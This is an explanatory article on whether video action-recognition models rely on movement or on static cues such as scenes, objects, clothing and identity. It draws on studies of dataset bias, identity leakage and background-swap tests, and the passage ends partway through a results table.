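# Do activity-recognition models learn the action or the person performing it?

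## What does it mean for a model to learn the person instead of the action?

An action-recognition model takes a short video clip and labels what people are doing in it, choosing from a fixed list of actions such as diving, drinking, shaking hands and fighting. A correct label does not show which parts of the clip the model used. A clip of a fight also shows a street, a bottle, clothes and particular people, and the model can learn to predict "fighting" from any of these if they appear with fights often enough in the training clips.

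### How developers train and score an action classifier

Activity-recognition models are trained on labelled video clips. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) describes one of the most widely used collections. The first version of the dataset has 400 actions and 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video. Paid online workers watched the candidate clips and answered whether they could see a person performing the named action. To be included, a clip needed a yes from three workers out of at most five.

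For each action, the collection has 250 to 1,000 clips for training, 50 for validation (choosing settings along the way) and 100 for the final test. During training, the model scores every label for each clip, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, so that the correct label scores higher. The developers then run the finished model on the test clips. Top-1 accuracy is the share of clips for which the highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest. Kay and colleagues preferred top-5 because a clip may show two actions, such as texting while driving, but carry only one of the two labels.

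The model can lower its training error by using any pattern in the clip that helps predict the label, whether or not that pattern involves movement.

The three main forms of input are colour frames, optical flow and skeletons. Colour frames are ordinary video. Optical flow estimates how far and in which direction each point of the image moves from one frame to the next. A skeleton is a list of joint positions over time, which comes from depth sensors such as Microsoft's Kinect or from pose-estimation software, as *3D Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* (2025) explains. Colour frames show faces, clothes and rooms. Flow discards much of that detail and skeletons discard nearly all of it, though skeletons can still show the proportions of the body.

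Several families of model read these inputs. *A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026) describes the three best known:

- Two-stream networks run one image network on colour frames and another on optical flow, then merge the two predictions.
- 3D convolutional networks use small learned filters that extend over time as well as over the image.
- Video transformers cut the clip into blocks of space and time and compute how strongly each block should influence the others.

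Graph networks treat the joints of a skeleton as connected points, and video-language models learn from clips paired with text. A newer kind of system learns from unlabelled video first. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), for example, trained a large network to predict missing parts of videos, froze it, and then added a small trained classifier for each task.

A model's architecture family does not settle which evidence it uses. *Video Understanding by Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares copies of one transformer trained on different datasets. On the same cooking video, the copy trained on Kinetics attended mostly to the ginger, garlic and coriander, while the copy trained on Something-Something, a dataset about handling objects, followed the path of the knife. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from attention maps.

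### Static cues, motion cues and shortcuts

A static cue is anything visible in a single frame, such as the place, an object, clothing or a face, while a motion cue appears only in the change between frames. *RESOUND* (Li, Li and Vasconcelos, 2018) further divides motion into short-term motion across a pair of frames and longer dynamics. For example, the triple jump and the long jump in an Olympic broadcast share a stadium and both consist of running and jumping, so they differ only in how those movements are arranged over several seconds.

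Static cues are often good evidence. The label "playing piano", for example, partly means that there is a piano. Li and colleagues see nothing intrinsically wrong with a system that uses such regularities, but they worry that a dataset that object detectors can solve supports no conclusion about recognising actions. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) uses the term static bias for the tendency to predict from background or objects rather than from what the human is doing.

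"Shortcut" is a narrower term than "static cue". It means a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means, and that fails when the pairing between cue and label changes. The idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could have separated the training pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location, and it learned location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions varied.

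Researchers usually make a test set by splitting one collection at random. Both parts then contain the same accidental pairings, so all three rules pass the test.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, put this in a formula. Let *y* be the label, *x* the clip, and *z* a nuisance, meaning something that shows up in the clip but does not define the label. For a data source *D*:

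p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, y)

The formula's factors describe, in order, the label (fight or no fight), a nuisance *z* that may depend on the label (who is in the clip), and the clip that results from both. Only the middle factor carries the subscript *D*, so how often a given person appears in fights can vary between data sources, but what a fight by that person looks like does not. A model fitted to the training source will use *z* because *z* is informative there. Puli and colleagues give a numerical example in which the nuisance rises with the label in training and falls with it at test. The best predictor for the training data then does worse at test than one that ignores its input.

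### Scene, object, appearance, identity

Two of the four kinds of nuisance cues in action recognition are scene cues and object cues. Scene cues come from the background. For example, a basketball court is enough to separate "basketball dunk" from "soccer juggling". Object cues come from things people hold or use. Which of the two dominates can vary by dataset. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) reports that Kinetics has a background dependence and Something-Something has a strong object bias.

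Actor-appearance cues are features of how the person looks, including clothing, skin colour and build. Li and colleagues mention "military marching", where the videos usually show groups in uniform. Age can also be a cue. Kay and colleagues found that their classifier mislabelled many clips in which the person crying was not a baby.

Identity cues, such as a face, a shirt number or a personal way of moving, single out one individual. They are the only one of the four types of cue that need not be static. In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected free throws by 120 professional basketball players and trained video models to name the player. Removing faces and clothes did not remove identity, since models given only silhouettes still reached competitive accuracy from habits such as foot placement and the bend of the elbow.

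The boundary between appearance and identity depends on who is in the dataset. A red jacket is an appearance cue if a whole team wears it, but it identifies a man if he is the only one wearing it.

### The man in the red jacket

Suppose a collection has 100 clips, 50 of them fights. A man in a red jacket appears in 45 of the fights and 5 of the other clips. We can apply the rule "red jacket means fight, no red jacket means no fight" to three sets of 100 clips that differ only in who appears in each clip.

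| Casting | Jacket in the 50 fights | Jacket in the 50 other clips | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 45 | 5 | 45 + 45 = 90% |
| Jacket unrelated to the label | 25 | 25 | 25 + 25 = 50% |
| Casting reversed | 5 | 45 | 5 + 5 = 10% |

The model uses the same rule in every row, and that rule doesn't depend on whether anyone throws a punch. A random split of the original clips would on average reproduce only the first row, so the developers would report 90% and might reasonably believe that their model detects fights.

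The numbers in the last row are made up, but a real network has also dropped below chance. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained a small network to name which of four shapes an image showed. Each shape had its own surface texture, which usually appeared with it during training. When the texture was highly reliable, ordinary training gave 89% accuracy on images where the texture matched the shape. On images where the texture belonged to a different shape, accuracy was 6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the network named the shape that went with the texture 88% of the time.

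### When the person predicts the label, and when the person does not

The red jacket illustrates the first way identity can help, which is that the person predicts the label. A model that recognises the man can give the right answer. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) gives a medical example with four people. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to the disease here. But if ten recordings of each person are split at random between training and test sets, any test recording at 0.4 comes from someone whose diagnosis is already in the training data, and accuracy reaches 100%. On new people, it would be about 50%.

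*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* describes a classifier trained on recordings of brain activity only to tell people apart, with no access to diagnoses. Replacing each predicted name with that person's diagnosis afterwards separated depressed from healthy participants perfectly. Because the classifier only had to recognize people it had trained on, this perfect score could not show whether the recordings contained signs of depression. They did, since a classifier that had to diagnose new people scored 0.959 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

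Video datasets can also link an action to a particular person by accident. Kay and colleagues note that UCF-101, an older dataset, has seven clips from one video of the same person brushing their hair. To avoid this, they took only one clip from each video for Kinetics.

Counting how often each person appears under each label reveals this first failure, since some people will appear mostly under one label, but it does not reveal the second. If ten people are each recorded in five fights and five other activities, there are again 100 clips and 50 fights. Each person appears in as many fights as non-fights, so guessing the label from the person's identity alone is right 50% of the time, the same as chance.

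Now suppose each person's fights were filmed on one afternoon and their other activities on another. Five of the people wore blue to fight and grey otherwise, and the other five did the reverse. A model that uses only shirt colour will also be right 50% of the time. A model that uses both person and shirt colour can be right 100% of the time, because Anna wears blue only when fighting and Ben only when not. If the developers hold out one fighting clip and one other clip of each person for the test, a model can memorise the twenty combinations of person and shirt colour from the remaining 80 clips and label all 20 test clips correctly. It can still only guess for an eleventh person, because it has not seen which colour that person wears to fight.

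The measure of bias in *RESOUND* shows why the count misses this. Li and colleagues score a collection's bias towards some type of evidence as the logarithm of the best accuracy that evidence allows, divided by chance accuracy. For the red jacket this is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59 with natural logarithms. For identity among the ten people it is log(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero. The useful information sits in the combination. Puli and colleagues call such features mixed functions of label and nuisance, and show that a model can rely on them even when the nuisance by itself predicts nothing. (Their formula assumes that the same nuisance values occur in every data source, so an entirely new person is a harsher change than the ones they analyse.)

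Besides crude cues like shirts, a model can memorise how Anna's guard looks when she fights and how her arms hang when she walks. Some of this will carry over to strangers, because people fight in broadly similar ways, so the model then loses only some of its accuracy on new people. *How Validation Methodology Influences Human Activity Recognition Mobile Systems* describes this problem for phone sensors, where an ordinary random split puts the same person's activity patterns into both training and test data. In one phone dataset of 30 people who all performed the same six activities, Saeb and colleagues measured an error of 2% on people the model had trained on and about 7% at best on new people.

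When the same people appear in training and test data, recognising them raises the score. This overlap is called identity leakage. Testing can avoid it with a person-disjoint split, in which nobody appears in both sets. The split reveals whether a model relies on the memorised combinations, or on the red jacket if only one man wears it. It doesn't reveal the jacket shortcut if every fighter wears red, because the new people in the test set will wear it too.

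Max Little, who reviewed the Saeb paper, raised a similar objection in Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. He argued that if all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, splitting the data by person doesn't separate the effects of age from those of illness. He added that a model may score lower on new people partly because the training set wasn't varied enough to cover them. That seems right, so the gap between scores on the two kinds of split is a warning sign but an imprecise measure of memorisation.

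### A cue in the features and a cue behind the answer

Both failures concern what the model's answer depends on. Much research measures only whether a cue is present in the model's features, the internal numbers from which it computes the label. The standard tool is a probe, a small separate classifier that researchers train on those features to predict, say, who is in the clip. If the probe succeeds, the features contain information about identity, but the action label may not depend on it.

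*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, sets out three grades of evidence. The weakest is that a probe works on data like its own training data. A stronger one is that the same probe, without retraining, still works after a deliberate change to the relevant part of the input. The strongest, and the only one that shows the model uses the information, comes from editing the signal inside the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Amnesic probing, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises, does this by deleting the information a probe has found and measuring what the model does without it. Probe accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how much the task depends on the information.

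A model can fail to use information that a probe reads easily, and it can use information that a probe barely detects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both cases in image transformers that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but swapping in values from another image did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same swap flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

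Park and colleagues show perhaps most clearly that the information present in a representation does not determine what a classifier uses. They froze ten image representations and trained only a simple classifier on top of each to name handwritten digits with textured strokes. When texture matched the digit no more often than chance in training, the classifier correctly named 59% of digits in images where the two conflicted. When texture always matched the digit in training, it correctly named 0.5%. The frozen networks were the same both times, and only the pairing of texture and digit in the classifier's training data differed.

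A test can also fail to detect the difference. Two models might have features that reveal identity equally well, but one might label the ten people's clips by their movements and the other by the memorised shirts. Both could score 100% on the held-out clips. Swapping Anna's and Ben's shirts would show which model relies on the shirts.

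## Why do still details win over movement during training?

Models come to rely on static cues because action datasets are full of cues that predict the label, and because these are easier to learn than movement. A model might learn the movement first if the cues were harder to learn, and using them would not reduce the training error if they didn't help predict the label.

### How much a single frame gives away

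The man in the red jacket was an invented example, but Li and colleagues measured the same kind of bias in seven established datasets. Written out, their bias score is

B(D, φ) = log [ M(D, φ) / M_rnd ]

Here *D* is the dataset, φ is one kind of feature, such as object features, M(D, φ) is the best accuracy those features allow, and M_rnd is chance accuracy.

To estimate object bias, Li and colleagues went through five steps:

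1. They took an image network that had already learned to recognise the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.
2. They froze the network and ran it on individual video frames, which turned each frame into a list of 2,048 numbers.
3. They trained a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of those numbers, to name the action.
4. They applied the classifier to 25 evenly spaced frames from each test clip, averaged the scores and took the highest-scoring action.
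5. They divided the resulting accuracy by chance accuracy and took the logarithm.

The same procedure was repeated for scene bias with a network trained on 365 kinds of place, and for person bias with one trained on 204 attributes of people. The classifier processes one frame at a time, and averaging discards the order of the frames, so none of the accuracy can come from changes between frames. Some of it may come from posture, which is visible in a single frame and is often part of the action.

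UCF101 has 101 actions, so chance accuracy is 1/101, or about 0.99%. Its object bias is 4.33. Li and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm, but natural logarithms give plausible values. With that base, accuracy was about 76 times chance (e^4.33), which means a model using only object features from still frames could name the action in about 75% of the test clips.

The last column of this table applies the same conversion to all seven datasets.

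| Dataset | Actions | Object bias | Scene bias | Person bias | Accuracy from object features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 72% |
| Hollywood2 | 10 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 54% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 2.92 | 2.98 | 46% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.09 | 4.23 | 75% |
| Charades | 157 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.04 | 5% |
| ActivityNet | 200 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 20% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.31 | 23% |

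Kinetics has the highest object bias and UCF101 the second highest. But the scores are not directly comparable, because a dataset with more actions has a lower chance accuracy and can therefore reach a higher bias. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 5.99 for Kinetics but only 1.79 for KTH. So KTH gets a low score even though 72% of its clips can be classified correctly from object features. The accuracy column better shows how well a model could do without using movement. UCF101 is high on both bias and accuracy.

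Collecting more clips does not solve the problem, since clips that pair the same objects with the same actions only repeat the pattern. Kinetics, the largest of the seven datasets, has the highest object bias.

The three bias scores are also close to each other within each dataset, and Li and colleagues conclude that the biases depend on one another. Part of the reason may be that all three networks see the whole frame, so the "object" features for a basketball, for example, also contain information about the court behind it. The scores are good evidence that static cues predict the label, but they don't reliably identify which cues do.

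These values are lower bounds, because the formula is defined for the best possible classifier, and they come from only one 2018 image network and one classifier for each kind of cue. Newer image features would probably raise them.

### Naming the action from a list of objects

A more recent method separates objects from the rest of the frame by describing the video in words. Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, took eight frames from each clip and had a vision-language model (a system that takes images and text) describe each one. A language model then reduced each description to a list of visible objects, such as "makeup brush, makeup sponge". Seven people who checked frames from UCF101 could see 87.6% of the listed objects, and the researchers classed about 6% as invented by the model.

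The next step was to guess the action from the object lists alone, using two methods. The first used a text-embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that related texts lie close together, to pick the action label closest to each list. This involves no training on the dataset, so it captures only general knowledge, such as the link between a piano and "playing piano". The second trained a linear classifier on the lists from the dataset's training clips, which can also learn accidental pairings, such as the mirrors and flower bouquets that often appear behind people applying makeup.

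| Dataset | General knowledge only | After training on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 63.3% | 80.3% |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.9% | 60.7% |
| Something-Something | 5.3% | 13.6% |

Shvetsova and colleagues interpret the difference between the columns as a sign of accidental pairings. Such pairings probably explain part of it, but training also teaches the classifier how the dataset uses its labels, so not all of the difference is accidental.

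Using lists of verbs in place of objects gave only 24.8% on Kinetics-400 without training, about half as much as objects. This is weaker evidence against movement than it seems, because the verbs came from descriptions of still frames, which capture movement poorly.

To find out how many test clips the problem affects, the researchers trained and prompted nine variants of the object-only classifier. They counted a clip as object-biased only if all nine named its action correctly. By this standard, 73% of UCF101 test clips are object-biased, as are 55% in Kinetics-400, 48% in Kinetics-700, 24% in Moments in Time and 7% in Something-Something.

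Removing these clips leaves a debiased test set. Shvetsova and colleagues compared 24 video models on the full and debiased sets, freezing each model and training a small classifier on top. All-in-One, a video-language model, fell from 84.5% to 63.1% on UCF101 and from 66.9% to 42.6% on Kinetics-400. Drops on Something-Something were only a few points.

The debiased sets also changed how models compared. A VideoMAE V2 model and an Unmasked Teacher model both scored 99.0% on the full UCF101 test, but 98.1% and 96.8% respectively on the debiased set. A VideoMAE model and a VideoMamba model, both trained on Kinetics, switched rank between the full and debiased UCF101 sets, so a developer's choice between them would depend on which clips were in the test.

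The drops are consistent with Shvetsova and colleagues' conclusion that current models rely heavily on objects, but don't establish it. Clips with clearly visible, typical objects may also be sharper, better framed and easier to recognise from movement, so removing them could lower the score of even a model that ignored objects. Debiasing also changes the mix of actions, because it removes most clips of actions like "apply eye makeup". In a second version that kept the original proportions of each action, All-in-One's drop on UCF101 shrank from 21.4 points to 11.6. Differences between models are easier to interpret, since every model is tested on the same remaining clips.

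### Models learn objects before verbs

Plentiful static cues would matter less if models learned movement just as quickly. In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) used clips from Something-Something to test whether they do. They chose ten verbs, including "moving something up" and "pushing something from left to right", and ten objects, including a battery, a book and a spoon. All 100 combinations appeared in the 2,555 training clips.

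The model was a vision transformer trained from scratch, so it had no prior knowledge of objects. Two linear classifiers used the same summary of the clip, one to predict the verb and the other to predict the object. The object classifier improved much faster and reached higher accuracy. Because every object appeared with every verb, skewed pairings cannot easily explain the gap. Ahn and colleagues attribute it to verbs being harder to recognise, because one frame is often enough to identify an object, while a verb usually requires comparing several.

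The size of the gap probably depends on the choice of verbs. Several of the ten form opposite pairs, such as pushing left and pushing right, that differ only in the order of the frames. A set that included tearing and pouring, which leave traces visible in a single frame, might have shown a smaller gap.

Ahn and colleagues combined this difference in difficulty with a biased dataset. They took four verbs and four objects and trained on only four of the sixteen combinations, with 40 clips of each, so that each object always appeared with the same verb. Their model was CLIP, which is pretrained to match still images with captions, with small trainable parts added to adapt it to video. On the twelve combinations left out of training, it still recognised the objects well, but its verb accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing.

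During training, the model could have named the verb from the object or the object from the movement, and either rule would have fitted every clip. If both rules had been equally easy to learn, object accuracy should have fallen on the new combinations as much as verb accuracy did. Only verb accuracy collapsed, which is good evidence that models rely on the easier cue when both fit the data.

The usual training objective helps explain why a model that has learned to use the object does not also learn the movement. If the model gives the correct label a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, and the gradient that raises the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. With four verbs, an untrained model starts near *p* = 0.25, so 1 − *p* is about 0.75. Once the model has used the object to raise *p* to 0.99, 1 − *p* is 0.01 and the gradient is 75 times smaller. Movement still predicts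 the verb, but there is hardly any error left for the model to reduce by learning it.

This argument is strongest when the still detail always predicts the right action. If it is misleading in one clip in ten, the model keeps making large errors on those clips until it learns to use the movement or memorises the clips.

Real datasets lie between the balanced set and the fully biased one. The larger collection that Ahn and colleagues drew on contains only 12.8% of the possible combinations of its verbs and objects, and a collection they assembled from kitchen videos contains 7.5%. They trained an existing recognition method, C2C, on the larger collection and tested it on new combinations. Early in training, C2C predicted a combination from the training data in 53% of its mistakes, and by the end it did so in 63%. Its verb features also changed little when the researchers reversed the order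 of the frames, with a similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the two sets of features point in the same direction. A model with such features will struggle to tell opening from closing.

### How reliable the cue is, and when

Park and colleagues also tested the steps between the two extremes of their digit experiment, in which the texture matched the digit either always or only by chance. Cue precision is their name for the probability *p* that an image carries the texture of its own class. For *K* classes, the information that the texture *T* gives about the label *Y* is

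I(Y; T) = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ [ (1 − p) / (K − 1) ]

With ten classes, the texture gives no information about the label at *p* = 0.1, because it matches the label only as often as it would by chance. At *p* = 1 it gives log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, enough to determine the label.

The table shows accuracy on images whose texture belongs to a different class. The digit results come from that experiment. The photo results come from networks trained end to end on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with textures laid over them. The last column gives the same photo networks' accuracy after one more pass through training images where texture was a highly reliable guide to the class.

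| Texture matches the label | Information | Digits | Photos | Photos, after one more biased pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 bits | 58.9% | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 25% | 0.13 bits | 56.8% | 24.3% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 0.74 bits | 50.5% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 1.72 bits | 38.3% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 3.32 bits | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

For the digits, most of the drop in accuracy occurs between 75% and 100%, as expected if exceptions force the classifier to use the shape. For the photos, accuracy has already fallen to 8.8% when a quarter of the images are exceptions, so a fair number of exceptions doesn't always prevent a large drop.

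The last column matters most for practice. Networks that had first trained with an uninformative texture lost nearly all of their advantage in a single pass, and after 48 passes every network followed the texture on every conflicting image. Early training with an unreliable cue therefore only delays the shortcut. Developers often pretrain a video model on one dataset and finish training on a smaller one. These results suggest that the pairings in the smaller dataset could undo whatever pretraining achieved.

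Degrading the images did not help either. When the digit images were poor quality but the texture always matched the label, accuracy on conflicting images was only 3.8%. A cue's influence depends on whether it predicts the label, and a blurry cue can still predict it.

All of this work used still images and artificial textures. The competing evidence was shape, which is also visible in a single frame, so applying the results to movement is an extrapolation. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest evidence on timing during training in video models. It compared a model's internal responses to pairs of clips. Some pairs had the same frames in different orders, and others had the same movement but different colours and textures. A unit encodes static information if it responds similarly when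 the frames are shuffled, and dynamic information if it responds similarly when the colours and textures change. In the two action models followed through training, the balance between static and dynamic units was largely settled by the halfway point.

### What pretraining on still images adds

Many video models start from a network trained on photographs, which already has features for objects and places but none for change over time. A linear classifier on these ImageNet features reaches 75% accuracy on UCF101 before any layer of the network has adapted to video. Using these existing features is therefore the quickest way to reduce the error at the start of training.

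The shortcut also appears without image pretraining. When Ahn and colleagues repeated their test with four verbs and four objects on a randomly initialised model, its verb accuracy on new combinations also fell below chance. Pretraining probably strengthens a tendency that the data and the difference in difficulty already create.

Pretraining on video may weaken a model's preference for still details, known as static bias. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) reports that ordinary supervised pretraining on large video datasets reduced this bias more than two pretraining methods designed for that purpose did. Models pretrained without labels, or on video and text together, remained vulnerable to it.

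Ahn and colleagues found more mixed results when they compared CLIP with InternVideo2, a model pretrained on video. With C2C, verb accuracy on new combinations was 54.4% for CLIP and 63.3% for InternVideo2. InternVideo2's advantage disappeared with simpler adaptation methods, which gave 39.2% for CLIP and 36.5% for InternVideo2. The researchers also adapted the two models differently and gave them different numbers of frames, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, it suggests that knowledge of movement gained in pretraining helps only if later training preserves it.

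### A shortcut on offer is not always a shortcut taken

Bias scores and object lists describe datasets, so they don't show how much a particular model uses movement. The 75% for UCF101 means a model could name three quarters of the clips without using movement, but a model that scores 95% might use movement in all of them. Models trained on the same data also differ in how much they depend on static features. *REPAIR* (2019) found that C2D, which labels each frame separately, depended on them much more than two other action models, TSN and I3D, did.

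Kowal and colleagues found a similar difference between two networks trained on Something-Something. In the network that received eight widely spaced frames, by their measure, 32.6% of the units in the last layer encoded static information and 23.6% encoded dynamic information. In the network that received 32 closely spaced frames, 23.0% encoded static information and 28.5% encoded dynamic information.

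Training on a dataset with little static bias does not guarantee that a model will encode mainly movement. Li and colleagues designed Diving48 to offer few static cues, but when Kowal and colleagues trained the network with widely spaced frames on it, 34.0% of the network's units were static and 23.1% were dynamic.

These percentages describe what the features contain, but the model's answer may not depend on all of it. Kowal and colleagues tested this dependence directly in one network, trained on Something-Something, by switching off units in its last layer. Switching off the 70% of units that were most dynamic reduced accuracy by 5% more than switching off the 70% that were most static, so this network was using the movement it encoded.

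## What do models answer when the scene contradicts the action?

When the scene contradicts the action, most models name the action usually seen in that scene more often than the one the person is performing. Researchers measure this with a cue-conflict test. They show the model clips in which the movement and the scene suggest different labels, such as a person playing the violin on a baseball field, and count how often its answer matches each. The test needs only the model's answers, whereas switching off units to find out what a network depends on requires being able to edit the network.

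### Pasting a person into the wrong scene

In 2022, Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, introduced the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT), which makes such clips automatically from existing labelled videos. It works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network marks the pixels in each frame that belong to a person.
2. An inpainting network, which fills gaps in a video with plausible content, replaces those pixels. This gives a background-only video.
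3. For a human-only video, the software keeps the person's pixels and paints everything else in the average colour of the whole dataset. (The average colour of the single frame could give away a green pitch or blue water.)
4. For an action-swap video, the software pastes the person from one clip onto the background-only version of another.

A random swap takes the new background from a clip of any other action, a close swap from one of the five actions with the most similar scenes, and a far swap from one of the 200 with the least similar scenes. A same-action swap takes the background from a different clip of the same action.

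Chung and colleagues swapped backgrounds only in clips where the person filled between 5% and 50% of every frame. That left 5,631 of the 19,877 Kinetics validation clips, and they gave each one three different backgrounds.

HAT scores models on the swaps in two ways. Swap human accuracy is the share of videos for which the model predicts the person's action, and swap background error is the share for which it predicts the action that belongs to the background. The two can add up to less than 100%, because the model can also predict a third action.

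### The results for 74 models in 2022

Chung and colleagues ran the test on 74 models trained on Kinetics. On random swaps, the models predicted the person's action 16.8% of the time on average and the background's action 29.5% of the time. Guessing among 400 labels would give 0.25% for each, so both the person and the background influenced the predictions, but the background had more influence. The models predicted neither action the remaining 54% of the time.

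The results for one of the more accurate models, a SlowFast network, show how the answers shift with the background:

| Video | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | same action |
| Background only | no person | 56.1% |
| Same-action swap | 69.6% | same action |
| Close swap | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| Random swap | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| Far swap | 15.4% | 40.0% |

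The models kept around 70% of their original accuracy when the person was removed. For the TSM family of models, the share was 0.703 with dense sampling, which takes frames close together around one moment, and 0.675 with uniform sampling, which spreads them over the whole clip. Chung and colleagues suspect that a short window contains too little of the movement for the model to learn it. Kowal and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Something-Something, where the network with closely spaced frames encoded more movement, but that network also received four times as many frames. The TSM comparison is probably a fairer test of sampling, although the difference is small and the published models that Chung and colleagues used may also differ in other settings.

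A share of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of a model's correct answers on ordinary clips depend on the background, because removing the person leaves the model only the background to use. HAT also counts held objects as background, so a background-only clip of someone drinking coffee may still contain the mug. The swaps are better evidence of what a model relies on, because they contain both cues and the model has to favour one.

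More pretraining did not clearly shift that balance. Pretraining one network on a very large video collection raised its swap human accuracy from 19.5% to 25.3%, but its background error also rose, from 30.8% to 32.1%. The network apparently got better at recognising both the action and the scene.

### Does the editing cause the errors?

A pasted person may have ragged edges, missing hands or the wrong lighting, so a model might base its answer on the background only because the editing damaged the image of the person.

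The same-action swap is a control for this. It involves the same cutting, filling and pasting, but the new background matches the action. If pasted videos simply confused the models, accuracy would collapse here too. Instead, the models scored between about 58% and 73%. For SlowFast, pasting cost about 8 points and moving the person to a random background cost another 51. (The first figure is approximate, because the original accuracy covers all the validation clips and the swaps only some of them.)

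The same-action swap is an imperfect control because the background still matches the correct action, so a model could score well even if the pasted person were unrecognisable. SlowFast reaches 56.1% from backgrounds alone, so the pasted person seems to add only about 13 points. Damage to the person's image could therefore still explain part of the low human accuracy on random swaps.

A person pasted into another scene keeps their clothes, so a model whose answer matches the person may be relying on the clothes rather than the movement. Researchers later built two test sets, SCUBA and SCUFO, to separate static cues in the background from those in the foreground.

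Unedited clips avoid the editing problem. *Mimetics* (Weinzaepfel and Rogez, 2019) contains 713 YouTube clips of people miming 50 of the Kinetics actions. Some clips show mime artists on stage, others show people playing party games, and one shows football players pretending to bowl after scoring a goal. Weinzaepfel and Rogez made sure that a human observer could recognise each action. Most of the clips lack the action's usual setting but don't show a misleading one.

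A network trained on Kinetics colour frames named the right action in 8.6% of these clips, compared with 74.5% of ordinary Kinetics videos. Its accuracy was 4.5% on the 584 clips where neither an object nor the scene hinted at the action. Networks did slightly better overall when given optical flow (11.8%) or body-pose features (14.2%).

Factors other than missing context also contribute to these low scores. Mime artists exaggerate, and the colour network did half as well on them (4.9%) as on other people (9.8%). Kinetics also has separate labels for eating different foods, which are hard to tell apart when there is no food. Still, Chung and colleagues found that models with higher swap human accuracy also tended to do better on Mimetics, so the pasted videos seem to measure something that matters in real ones. This correlation is limited evidence, though, because stronger models might do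 better on both tests anyway.

Computer graphics allow a cleaner comparison because the background can change while the character and its movement stay identical. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded actors with motion capture, transferred the movements to a 3D character and placed it in front of different backgrounds. Given four possible answers, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 68.6% of the time with a matching background, 52.3% with a blank one and 37.2% with a misleading one. This 31-point range must come from the background, since nothing else changed. People scored about 99% in all three conditions, so the movements were recognisable.

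*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) used fully rendered scenes and found a similar effect in action classifiers. When the setting was an autumn park, the classifiers' answers shifted towards a few actions, such as golf, whatever the character was doing.

### Image-text models and video language models

In *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (December 2025), Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky extended HAT's random swaps to newer types of model. They tested a conventional classifier called Slow-Only, two image-text models (CLIP and SigLIP2) that match a picture to the closest caption, and InternVL3, a video language model that answers questions about a clip. InternVL3 chose from five options: the person's action, the background's action and three other actions chosen at random. They tested the other models both with five options and with all 400 Kinetics labels.

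The last column takes only the answers that named one of the two conflicting actions and gives the share that named the background's.

| Model | Options | Person's action | Background's action | Background's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% | 69% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% | 78% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% | 83% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% | 61% |
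| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% | 65% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 70% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% | 55% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% | 51% |

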